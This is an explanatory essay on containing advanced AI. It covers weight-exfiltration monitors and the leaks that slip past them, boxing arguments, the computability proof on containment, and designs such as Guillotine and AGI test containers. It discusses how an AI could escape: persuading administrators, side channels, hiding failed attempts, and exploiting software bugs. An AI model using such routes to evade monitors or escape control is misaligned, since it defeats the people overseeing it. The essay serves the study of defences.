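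The paper gives two different rates at which the checker labels honest tokens dangerous. The rate is below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% in the introduction, which is a hundred times lower. The lower figure is probably right, because the charts measure false positives in percent, but the paper has no table to confirm it.

In an answer of 500 tokens, a 1% false-positive rate would produce five false positives on average. A 0.01% rate would produce one in every 20 answers, which is still far too many for a security team to treat each one as an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to choose how to combine the results for many tokens into a decision.

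### Letting the evidence build up

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, took up that question in October. (Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.) They first tested the simplest policy, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, on simulated streams of 250 answers from four models. The policy missed the simpler of their two simulated leaks in every stream and raised the alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams.

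The false alarms came from honest noise, which occasionally produces a token that the checker classes as dangerous. This is almost certain to happen at least once in 250 answers. The simulated leak produced many mismatches, but the checker classed them as merely suspicious, and the policy ignored these regardless of their number. The result shows that a single token provides too little evidence to act on. It doesn't refute the work of Rinberg and colleagues, who had never recommended this policy.

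The alternative keeps a running score of the evidence, rather like a gambler's winnings. The score starts at 1 and changes after each complete answer. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 after an answer that contains one and by 0.5 after an answer that doesn't. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

10% × 5.5 + 90% × 0.5 = 1

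So the score doesn't tend to grow. Now suppose a leak raises the share of such answers to 50%. Every two answers will typically include one with the mismatch and one without, which together multiply the score by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. The score will pass 200 after about 11 answers.

The real monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a score of this kind has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200 on honest traffic, no matter how long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated the honest rate, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. A bound that holds for the whole run matters because a company would want to check the score after every answer for months, and ordinary statistical tests give too many false alarms when they are checked repeatedly.

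Counting answers with any mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers had at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore take into account the gap between the two leading tokens. Where the gap was narrowest, 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed from the replay, compared with fewer than 0.1% where it was widest. The monitor averages seven scores, each with a different minimum gap.

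The researchers calibrated the monitor on 250 honest answers from each model and then tested it on answers to 250 other prompts. The compromised server didn't know the seed in the simpler leak, but it did in the harder one, so it could make its mismatches resemble the noise in honest answers. The last column of the table shows the harder leak at the highest rate they tried.

| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before alarm, simpler leak | Harder leaks caught within 250 answers |
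|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The monitor caught the simpler leak in every stream and raised no false alarms on the honest streams. But the 1,000 streams for each setting all reshuffle the same 250 answers, so the results provide little evidence of how well the monitor would work on a different service.

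On the harder leak, the monitor did well with the first two models in the table and almost completely failed with the other two. Those two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Their honest answers contained more mismatches with a wide gap, so the leak added little that was unusual. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that a small rounding difference can send a token to a different part of such a model, but they caution that four models are too few to establish this. If they are right, the monitor may also fail with many of the largest open-weight models, which have the same design.

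The undetected leaks were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token and four bytes of text per token, a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would leak a little under one gigabyte a day. A one-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak, or about two months if compressed 16-fold.

The 1% guarantee also depends on the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts staying as they were during calibration. A commercial service changes all of these regularly, so its owner would have to recalibrate often, each time using answers from servers that were certainly not compromised. If an intruder was already inside, recalibration would set the monitor to treat the leak as normal.

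### A trusted checker and no other exit

The scheme depends on a checking server that the intruder doesn't control, but an intruder who can take over an inference server might be able to take over the checking server too. The checking server should be easier to defend because it handles only a sample of the traffic and has no customers waiting for it. It also needs to send out little more than a verdict, so its own egress limit can be extremely low. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate team could run it, with an almost complete air gap between the server and the rest of the company.

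The logs also have to be trustworthy. If an intruder could send a customer one answer and log another, the replay would still match the log. The intruder also mustn't be able to predict which answers the server will check, or to influence the seeds. Results for the harder leak suggest that it's worth keeping the seeds out of the inference server's reach, if the company can.

In a treaty between rival states, the data center's owner is the suspect, and neither side will trust the other's hardware. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) adapts the idea to this case. All traffic from the computers passes through the inspectors' device, which records a tamper-proof fingerprint of the encrypted data. The inspectors occasionally pick a random output, and the owner has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted it well. The better the prediction,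 the less room the output has for the results of forbidden work.

Replay would not detect self-exfiltration by a model that, working normally, put pieces of its weights into its answers. Replay tests whether the server faithfully ran the model, and the trusted copy would give the same answers. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that they offer no defense against this. The model would first need access to its own weights, though, and the egress limit would still apply.

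Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that leaks too slow for stealing weights could still carry small secrets. One such secret might be the key to an encrypted backup of the weights. A typical key is 256 bits long, about 60 billion times smaller than a two-terabyte model, so a company has to protect its keys and backups by means other than slowing leaks.

The weights must also have no other way out. Cankaya warns that even a closely watched link can carry information in the timing of messages or in the technical data that accompanies them, and suggests devices that rewrite the traffic to remove this information. Rinberg and colleagues assume that there are no such side channels, and that nobody steals the hardware or copies the weights through a developer's laptop. They say that their system is not enough on its own, and that distillation requires entirely different defenses.

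## The view that no box will hold a superintelligence

An egress limit can slow the theft of weights, but it does little to stop small harmful outputs. A message that persuades an engineer to make an exception fits in a few hundred bytes, and so does a recipe with a hidden flaw. People who think a superintelligence would escape any box worry mostly about outputs like these, and about ways out of the machine that its builders never considered.

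The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread this view with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, quotes him on why he expected an AI to get past its keepers eventually: "Human beings are not secure systems". Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) reports a stronger version of his view, that nobody could expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time".

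Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is just as pessimistic about the long run but still thought a box was worth designing. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol for confining an AI and claimed only that it might delay the damage. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called lasting confinement unlikely and hoped that his protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Bloom and Multicore likewise grant that boxing may add some safety while AI is being developed, though they don't expect it to last.

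### Weaknesses that the designer cannot list

The designer of a box can close only the escape routes they think of, and a system much more intelligent than the designer could presumably think of more.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the problem using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalised this to any system smarter than people, arguing that even someone who knows its goals can't predict the specific actions it will take to reach them.

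Arbital also describes a stronger form of the problem. If a superintelligence knew things about computers, physics or people that its keepers didn't, they might read its escape plan and see nothing wrong with it. Similarly, someone from the 11th century would understand the aim of cooling a house, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to do it, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

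LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* collects arguments on both sides of whether such unknown facts are likely to exist and to help a superintelligence escape. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. Human psychology seems especially likely to have many undiscovered weaknesses. On the other hand, some fields are well understood, and no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

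The Deep Blue example also proves less than it may seem to, because someone who can't predict a player's moves can sometimes predict the result. A chess player who has only a king left can't win, however brilliant, and a box is an attempt to put the AI in that position. Arbital concedes that a person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can always draw against a perfect player, but adds that this is true only while the player is limited to the board. Every computer is part of the physical world, which offers far more options than the game does.

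The main question is therefore whether the designer is right about which options exist. One of Bostrom's methods is physical containment. A summary of his book by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, explains that removing an AI's robot arms would not be enough because a processor can give off radio waves. The box may therefore also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them. The cage solves that problem, but the designer has to know about the radio waves to include it.

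The LessWrong page leaves open whether the highest reasonable probability of having really contained an AI, in a sandbox built under ideal conditions and allowing no rich outputs, is "more like 20% or 80%". Both figures would be alarming if the AI were dangerous, but neither supports Bostrom's claim that the AI would escape almost at once. I know of no way to derive a better number from the fact that designers overlook things.

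### One failure is enough

The keepers of a dangerous AI have to stop every attempt to get out, while the AI needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that the box holds through *n* attempts = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Box holds through 100 attempts | Box holds through 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
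| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

A model running as thousands of copies could make 10,000 escape attempts quickly, so a box that looks excellent in a short test may be poor protection over a year.

The formula leaves out what happens after a failed attempt, though. The keepers may notice it and switch the system off. Suppose they notice each failure with probability *q*, and that noticing one ends the matter. Then, however long the AI keeps trying:

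chance of escape before detection = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *q* is 10%, the chance of escape is about 0.1%. With no chance of detection, escape would be certain in the long run. These numbers are invented, but they show that the AI must also hide every failed attempt. A superintelligence might be very good at that. It could wait for a chance to make an attempt that looked like an ordinary fault. The calculation also assumes that the keepers shut the system down when they detect an attempt, rather than fix the fault and restart it.

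Some critics of Bostrom's book thought shutting an AI down would be fairly easy. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who suggested cutting the electricity, if necessary by closing the power station. That would work if someone did it before the system had a copy or a program running elsewhere. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the matter an engineering problem. He argued that people will change an AI's algorithms when they dislike its decisions, and will keep correcting its mistakes as they correct their own.

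Kelly's answer depends on people surviving each mistake with the power to correct it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, accept that this condition roughly holds for narrow AI, whose safety failures they consider about as serious as ordinary security failures. They expect failures of general AI to have a fundamentally different impact. A bank can refund its customers after a break-in and improve its security, but people who had lost control of a superintelligence might have no chance to build another box.

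In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) expects several tries at controlling weaker systems but only one at controlling the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Where human survival is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". No safety method, including a box, meets that standard. Yampolskiy accepts this, since he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any means. But a reader who thinks a 1% risk is much better than a 50% risk has a reason to want a box, even if it might fail.

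Boxing one AI also doesn't contain the AIs that other developers build. *Superintelligence 13* points out that an unboxed AI could overtake a boxed one as soon as some other developer is less careful. It therefore compares boxing to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term but doesn't solve the problem.

### Useful answers leave the box

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, rely less on the AI finding a clever way to escape. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that it is easy to keep an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete and letting no one near them. They say the result would be "safe, but useless", because the AI couldn't do what it was built to do.

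Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to one person, Alice, and the developers hope to get new technology from the conversation. If the technology is beyond what people could invent, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares call her the AI's "arms and legs" because she will order materials, build devices and run programs on its recommendation.

The argument about Alice is about more than persuasion, though readers often miss this. Even if no one could persuade her to do anything improper, she could still cause a disaster by following instructions that looked harmless. Yudkowsky also thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI could persuade people to release it, and he has played the AI in games where he got a human gatekeeper to let him out.

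Even watching an AI gives it some influence. The philosopher David Chalmers once suggested developing AI inside simulated worlds. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of his talk, describes a plan to use artificial evolution to produce ever more intelligent systems in a virtual reality that people created and monitored. There would be "no red pills", a reference to the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation. But anyone who monitors a simulation receives information from it and may act on what they learn. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that the danger of leakage is greatest in simulations that somebody observes. He thought that superintelligent beings might run unobserved simulations with little danger to themselves, leaving them overnight and collecting statistics at the end. The statistics would still be an output,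 but a very small one.

This suggests that the conflict between usefulness and isolation is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares take a more absolute view, arguing that once you let the AI affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process". That seems too strong for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If an AI factors a very large number into two smaller ones, anybody can check the answer by multiplying them, without trusting the AI. A computer can similarly check a mathematical proof if it is written out in enough detail.

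The argument is stronger for the things people most want from a superintelligence. No quick calculation shows whether a new drug is safe or whether a machine does only what its inventor claims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such an invention to examining a device built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you. *Superintelligence 13* suggests, more hopefully, that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how much of the useful work people can check.

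### A proof about containment

The arguments so far are informal. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and four colleagues looked for a firmer one in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer can solve. The first version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), described strict containment as theoretically and practically "infeasible". The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021 replaced "infeasible" with "impossible".

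Alfonseca and his co-authors begin by assuming a perfect box, in which experts can study a superintelligence for as long as they like before deciding whether to let it out. They quote Yampolskiy's advice never to do so "regardless of circumstances", and ask whether the experts could ever verify that release was safe.

In their model, a superintelligent machine runs a program *R* on an input *D*, which represents the state of the world. They split containment into two tasks:

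- Harm(*R*, *D*) works out whether running *R* on *D* will harm people, and answers true or false.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the program if the answer is true and lets it run if the answer is false.

The definition is strict in two ways. Harm must give the right answer in finite time for every program and every input. Control must let every harmless program run, so blocking every program doesn't solve the problem.

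The proof relies on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The usual argument for Turing's result starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. You could then use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If it would stop, the contrary program runs forever, and if it would run forever, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist.

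Alfonseca and his co-authors connect stopping to harm with a program of two lines, which they call HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, and does this:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Then harm people.

The first line harms nobody, since *T* runs in isolation. The second line runs only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if *T* stops.

For example, *T* could be a program that checks the odd numbers one by one and stops if it finds a perfect number, which is a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors (6 = 1 + 2 + 3). HaltHarm would then hurt people if an odd perfect number exists, and otherwise search forever. To decide whether it is harmful, you would have to settle a question in number theory that mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

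If Harm worked for every program, it would work for HaltHarm, and its answer would reveal whether *T* stops. Since *T* could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. So no such Harm can exist, and neither can Control, which depends on it.

To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, the researchers assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and can do at least one thing that harms people. Its possible behaviour then includes all the HaltHarm cases, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

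### One program instead of all programs

The proof is sound for the problem as defined, but its implications for a real box are less clear, partly because the proof concerns a test that must work for every program. Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular program stops, and one that prints "hello" and ends obviously does. Likewise, the theorem doesn't rule out a convincing proof that one particular AI is harmless.

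Yampolskiy discusses this objection in connection with Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result that Alfonseca and his co-authors also use. He agrees that, in theory, people can design an AI with the safety properties they want rather than having to deal with an arbitrary one. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that our chances of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space would be "roughly zero", but that this is fortunately not the task.

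Yampolskiy's reply is about who will build the first general AI. A top machine learning conference had some 10,000 attendees at the time, while a safety workshop there might have had 100, so he estimated that about 1% of researchers cared mainly about safety. If each of them were ten times as productive as the others, their share of the work would be:

(1 × 10) ÷ (1 × 10 + 99) ≈ 9%

That leaves a 91% chance, on his reckoning, that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI after all.

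Conference attendance is a crude guide to who builds what, but the larger problem is that Yampolskiy uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. The theorem covers any program whatsoever, whereas he means a program that its makers didn't design with safety in mind. A careless company's AI is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't show that nobody could analyse it. It may well be too complicated to analyse in practice, which is a good reason to worry that doesn't depend on the theorem.

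### Finite machines

Turing's result concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So for any real machine, someone could in principle find out whether a program stops by running it for that long.

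The wait would be impractically long. A computer with only 100 bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and going through a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. An ordinary laptop has billions of times as much memory.

A time limit is a more practical way around the problem. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a keeper who allows it a million tokens knows that it will stop. The limit also resolves the HaltHarm puzzle, because the keeper can run *T* in isolation for the permitted time and see whether it finishes. The keeper must still predict how the model's output will affect people once it leaves the machine, and no one can simulate the world well enough to be sure of that.

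Alfonseca and his co-authors acknowledge that finite cases differ from the general one. Their example is the busy beaver, a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers of every size, but an answer may still be found for any given size. The method has to become more complex without limit as the programs grow. When Alfonseca's team wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. An online collaboration resolved the last of them in 2024 and produced a computer-checked proof, so work on particular cases can succeed even where a general method is impossible.

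They argue more broadly that a superintelligence would be enormously more complicated than a five-state program. This is surely right, but it is an argument from difficulty, and the theorem does not strengthen it.

### A keeper who may refuse

The theorem also requires the keeper to let every harmless program run. Few people responsible for a dangerous AI would insist on that. They might prefer to run only programs that somebody has shown to be safe and refuse all others, including those they can't judge either way.

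| Keeper's rule | Runs harmful programs? | Blocks harmless programs? | Possible for all programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run nothing | No | Yes, all of them | Yes |
| Run only what has a proof of safety | No, if the proofs are sound | Yes, some of them | Yes |
| Run exactly the harmless ones | No | No | No |

Only the last rule is impossible. In the odd-perfect-number example, a keeper who follows the third rule needs no number theory. The keeper refuses because the program contains an instruction to harm people and nobody has shown that the program will never reach it. If no odd perfect number exists, the keeper refused unnecessarily but lost very little.

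The first of the paper's two answers is that an approximate method for deciding whether a machine is harmful can, at best, make its error rate arbitrarily small but not zero. This overlooks the difference between approving a harmful program and refusing a harmless one. The third rule's mistakes can all be refusals of harmless programs, and those refusals hurt nobody directly.

Their other, better answer is that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input, and they consider the available techniques unusable on that scale. Anyone who demanded proof before running a program might then refuse every useful one. This is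 the same conflict between usefulness and isolation, and it would be just as serious without Turing's theorem.

### Walls do not need to predict

Physical isolation doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A computer under a dozen meters of concrete is no more dangerous running HaltHarm than playing chess, because the instruction to harm people has nothing to act on. The proof also relies on isolation, since the first line of HaltHarm is harmless only because *T* runs cut off from the outside world.

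Whether a program does harm thus depends partly on what it is connected to, and a program that is harmless in a sealed room may be deadly in control of a weapon. This also makes it doubtful that Rice's theorem applies as directly as Alfonseca and his co-authors suggest. They state it for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, meaning any property that some machines have and others lack, but strictly it covers only non-trivial properties of what a program computes. Whether a program has more than ten lines, for example, is a non-trivial property that is easy to decide.

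"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" mentions a Faraday cage and doesn't deny that physical isolation would work. Its objection is that complete isolation would mean giving up the enormous benefits of superintelligence. So what it calls total containment is a perfect filter on a machine that people are using. It proves that no such filter can work for all programs, but it doesn't prove that a machine could escape complete isolation.

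The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, either. The program HaltHarm is two lines long and has no intelligence. Chalmers made a related point against another critic who drew conclusions about AI from computability theory. He argued that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so we can learn little about a system's intelligence from its class.

There is still a limit on automatic safety checks. No tool, even a superintelligent one, will ever give a correct verdict on every possible AI. Anyone who plans to test an AI in a box and release it if it passes needs evidence about that particular system, and the test may end without an answer.

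The same limit applies to phones. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove in general that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. The researchers doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

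## The view that containment can be engineered

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in a 2025 report for RAND called *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue that a superintelligence would be an extraordinarily capable attacker but would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. People may therefore be able to build reliable safeguards on those limits. This approach is similar to that of bridge engineers, who cannot prove that a bridge will never fall but decide what loads it must bear, add a margin and keep inspecting it.

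They present this as a hypothesis and don't promise a perfect defence. The safeguards they have in mind would make an attack slower and more expensive and give defenders more chances to notice it.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from ordinary computer security:

- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. A cipher is one, and so is a Faraday cage.
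- Protocols are rules for combining primitives, such as who sends which key to whom.
- Practices are the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable.
- A threat model states exactly what the attacker can do.

A threat model turns a vague question into one that people can answer. We can't say whether a cipher is safe from "a superintelligence", but we can calculate how long an attacker who has to guess the key would need. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. At 10³⁰ guesses per second, trying them all would take about 10⁴⁷ seconds, however intelligent the attacker is, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

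It might reveal a method better than guessing, though. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible for almost any cipher in use. People believe it is because decades of attempts to find one have failed. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics, so this time the defenders had a replacement ready. But it would have been wrong to treat the older algorithms as a fixed limit on what an AI can do.

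### Alice, Bob and AIvan

To show how the layers might work, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept. Each time the researchers assume AIvan has greater abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add another layer of protection.

They move their keys off any connected computer and shield their equipment so it doesn't leak information by radio. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

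The one-time pad is the strongest example of a limit that intelligence can't remove. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and encrypt each letter of the message by adding the corresponding letter of the key, starting again at A after Z. Suppose Alice sends "GO" with the random key "QK":

GO + QK = WY

AIvan intercepts "WY". But another key would have produced the same letters from a different message:

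NO + JK = WY

Every two-letter message has exactly one key that turns it into "WY", and all keys were equally likely, so AIvan learns only the length of Alice's message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that this holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has.

Alice has to get the key to Bob and both have to keep it secret, so AIvan would do better to ignore the cipher and try to deceive one of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes around a security protocol. They suggest that persuasion is uncertain and exposes the attacker to detection. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that nobody holds all of it.

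One objection is that human attackers, who are much less capable than AIvan, have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, for example, and criminals routinely talk employees out of their passwords. These attackers usually bypass the primitive and exploit the practices around it. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of the one-time pad, but it makes it much less certain that people can run a reliable system on top of it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that their hypothesis still needs to be formalised and tested.

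The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of boxing, which is deciding whether the AI's answers are safe to act on. AIvan is an outsider trying to read other people's messages, whereas a boxed AI that does useful work exchanges messages with people itself. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading its answers, but it doesn't help the recipient make that decision.

### A container for tests

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) addresses the narrower problem of how researchers can safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they know how capable it is or what it is trying to do. An AGI is an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.

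Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs in Mario games that let them run their own code. An AI that cares only about its score would treat such a bug as another feature of the game, like jumping. Without any ill will, it might then find a flaw in the software that emulates the console and run code on the host server, with its score rising at each step.

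Testers would like to discover such behaviour early, but the test may itself give the AI its chance to escape. Babcock and his co-authors therefore listed six things that a container should do:

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | Keep the AI off the internet and stop it from storing information between tests |
| Protect logs and debugging data | Ensure that researchers see what the AI really did |
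| Support tripwires | Stop the AI automatically if it leaves its permitted area |
| Make runs reproducible | Let researchers repeat strange behaviour and study it |
| Reset securely | Return the hardware to a clean state after each test |
| Isolate tests from each other | Prevent parallel experiments from exchanging information |

An air gap mainly helps with the first of these. It doesn't stop an AI from falsifying test records, and researchers who trusted those records might release the AI themselves.

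In 2016, no available software met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues thought developers could build a container by layering existing tools and adding a few new components. An AI would have to break through the inner layers before it could attack the outer ones, and each attempt could trigger an alarm.

They also sorted containment measures by how much trouble each one causes. Most of the examples below come from a fuller version of the proposal, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017).

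| Level | Burden on researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much as using a software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, ordinary sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Special hardware, outside supervision in real time, preventing the AI from remembering its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of usefulness or speed | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, a data center in a very inaccessible place |

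Earlier writers on boxing mostly discussed heavy measures because they imagined containing a superintelligence. Babcock and his co-authors doubted that working researchers would accept such measures. They expected responsible developers to accept medium measures at most, because a company that adopted heavy containment during a race would fall behind. They also warned that researchers who find a container too awkward may disable part of it to get their work done.

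For the 2017 guidelines, researchers searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtualization product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could contain a smarter-than-human system. Their answer was layering, and they proposed a prototype but did not build it. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a survey of the threats, lists unknown software flaws, misconfiguration and opaque hardware among the risks that remain after a developer has applied the usual controls.

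Their assumption that researchers control everything a contained AI learns is now outdated. They said researchers could withhold books on psychology and computer security, as well as details of the container, but developers now train language models on a large share of the public internet, quite possibly including these guidelines.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes new chips for running a hypervisor, a program that runs other software inside virtual computers and controls what that software can reach. A hypervisor normally shares a processor with the software it supervises, and the sharing leaves traces from which that software can learn about the hypervisor. To avoid this, the new chips would give the hypervisor and the AI model separate processor cores and separate memory.

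The model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, read or change their contents, and switch them off. They could also prevent the model from adding new program code, which is meant to block one way it could improve itself. To use a network, a disk or even a GPU, the model would have to leave a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor would examine the request and carry it out if it seemed reasonable.

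Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, calls the design "air-gapped". That is too strong, since a Guillotine model in normal operation can exchange any inputs and outputs with the outside world through monitored connections. It would lose those connections only if something went wrong:

| Isolation level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its monitored connections |
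| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | The model loses all connections, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them before restarting |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

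The hypervisor and the administrators' console would exchange regular signals, and the system would go offline if either stopped receiving them. Lost contact would therefore count as an alarm, whereas an owner can infer little from hearing nothing about stolen weights.

Seven administrators would control the console. Any three could impose a stricter level, but relaxing one would take five votes. An AI that had won over four of them could therefore neither loosen its restrictions nor stop the other three from tightening them. How much this helps depends on how persuasive the AI is. If it persuades each administrator with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting five or more votes is:

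| Chance of persuading one administrator | Chance of persuading at least five of seven |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 85% |

Voting protects very well against a mediocre manipulator, but it is slightly worse than a single gatekeeper against a very good one, because the AI can fail to persuade two of the seven administrators and still win the vote. The administrators also may not be independent. They are likely to have similar training and to see the same evidence, so an argument that convinces one may convince the rest.

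### What Guillotine takes for granted

Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct. The theorem of Alfonseca and his co-authors doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. It helps that the proof would be about the hypervisor rather than the AI, because programmers can keep a hypervisor small and simple, and other teams have already produced such proofs for small systems. A proof about the software would not rule out flaws in the chips, which the design also depends on.

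The design places the same trust in a detector that decides when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and his co-authors treat this detector as a black box. They suggest methods that might work, such as filtering the model's answers or watching its internal calculations, but don't claim to have solved the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about answers that look useful but cause harm when people act on them. Guillotine's hardware would ensure that the hypervisor could read everything the model sent, but a harmful answer would still get out unless the detector flagged it.

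*Guillotine* is a workshop paper that reports no prototype or tests. It calls its discussion speculative because the systems it aims to contain didn't exist when it was written. The chips its design requires don't exist either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a different safety feature for AI chips, warns that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace hardware already in use.

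*Airlock* (2026), a later design, tries to avoid the wait by using confidential computing, a feature of some existing processors that protects a program's memory even from the operating system of the machine it runs on. It aims to keep an agent's restrictions and activity logs intact after the agent takes over both its sandbox and the host computer. The design is less ambitious than Guillotine, and it still depends on the processor's own protections holding.

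### A box that only has to hold for a while

Many supporters of containment would accept temporary confinement. Babcock and colleagues agree with the pessimists that containment is "not a long-term solution". They see it as a way to develop AI that wouldn't need a container, because it had learned what people value and would help them find and fix its faults. Developers are very unlikely to get those properties right on the first attempt, and a container might let them try again.

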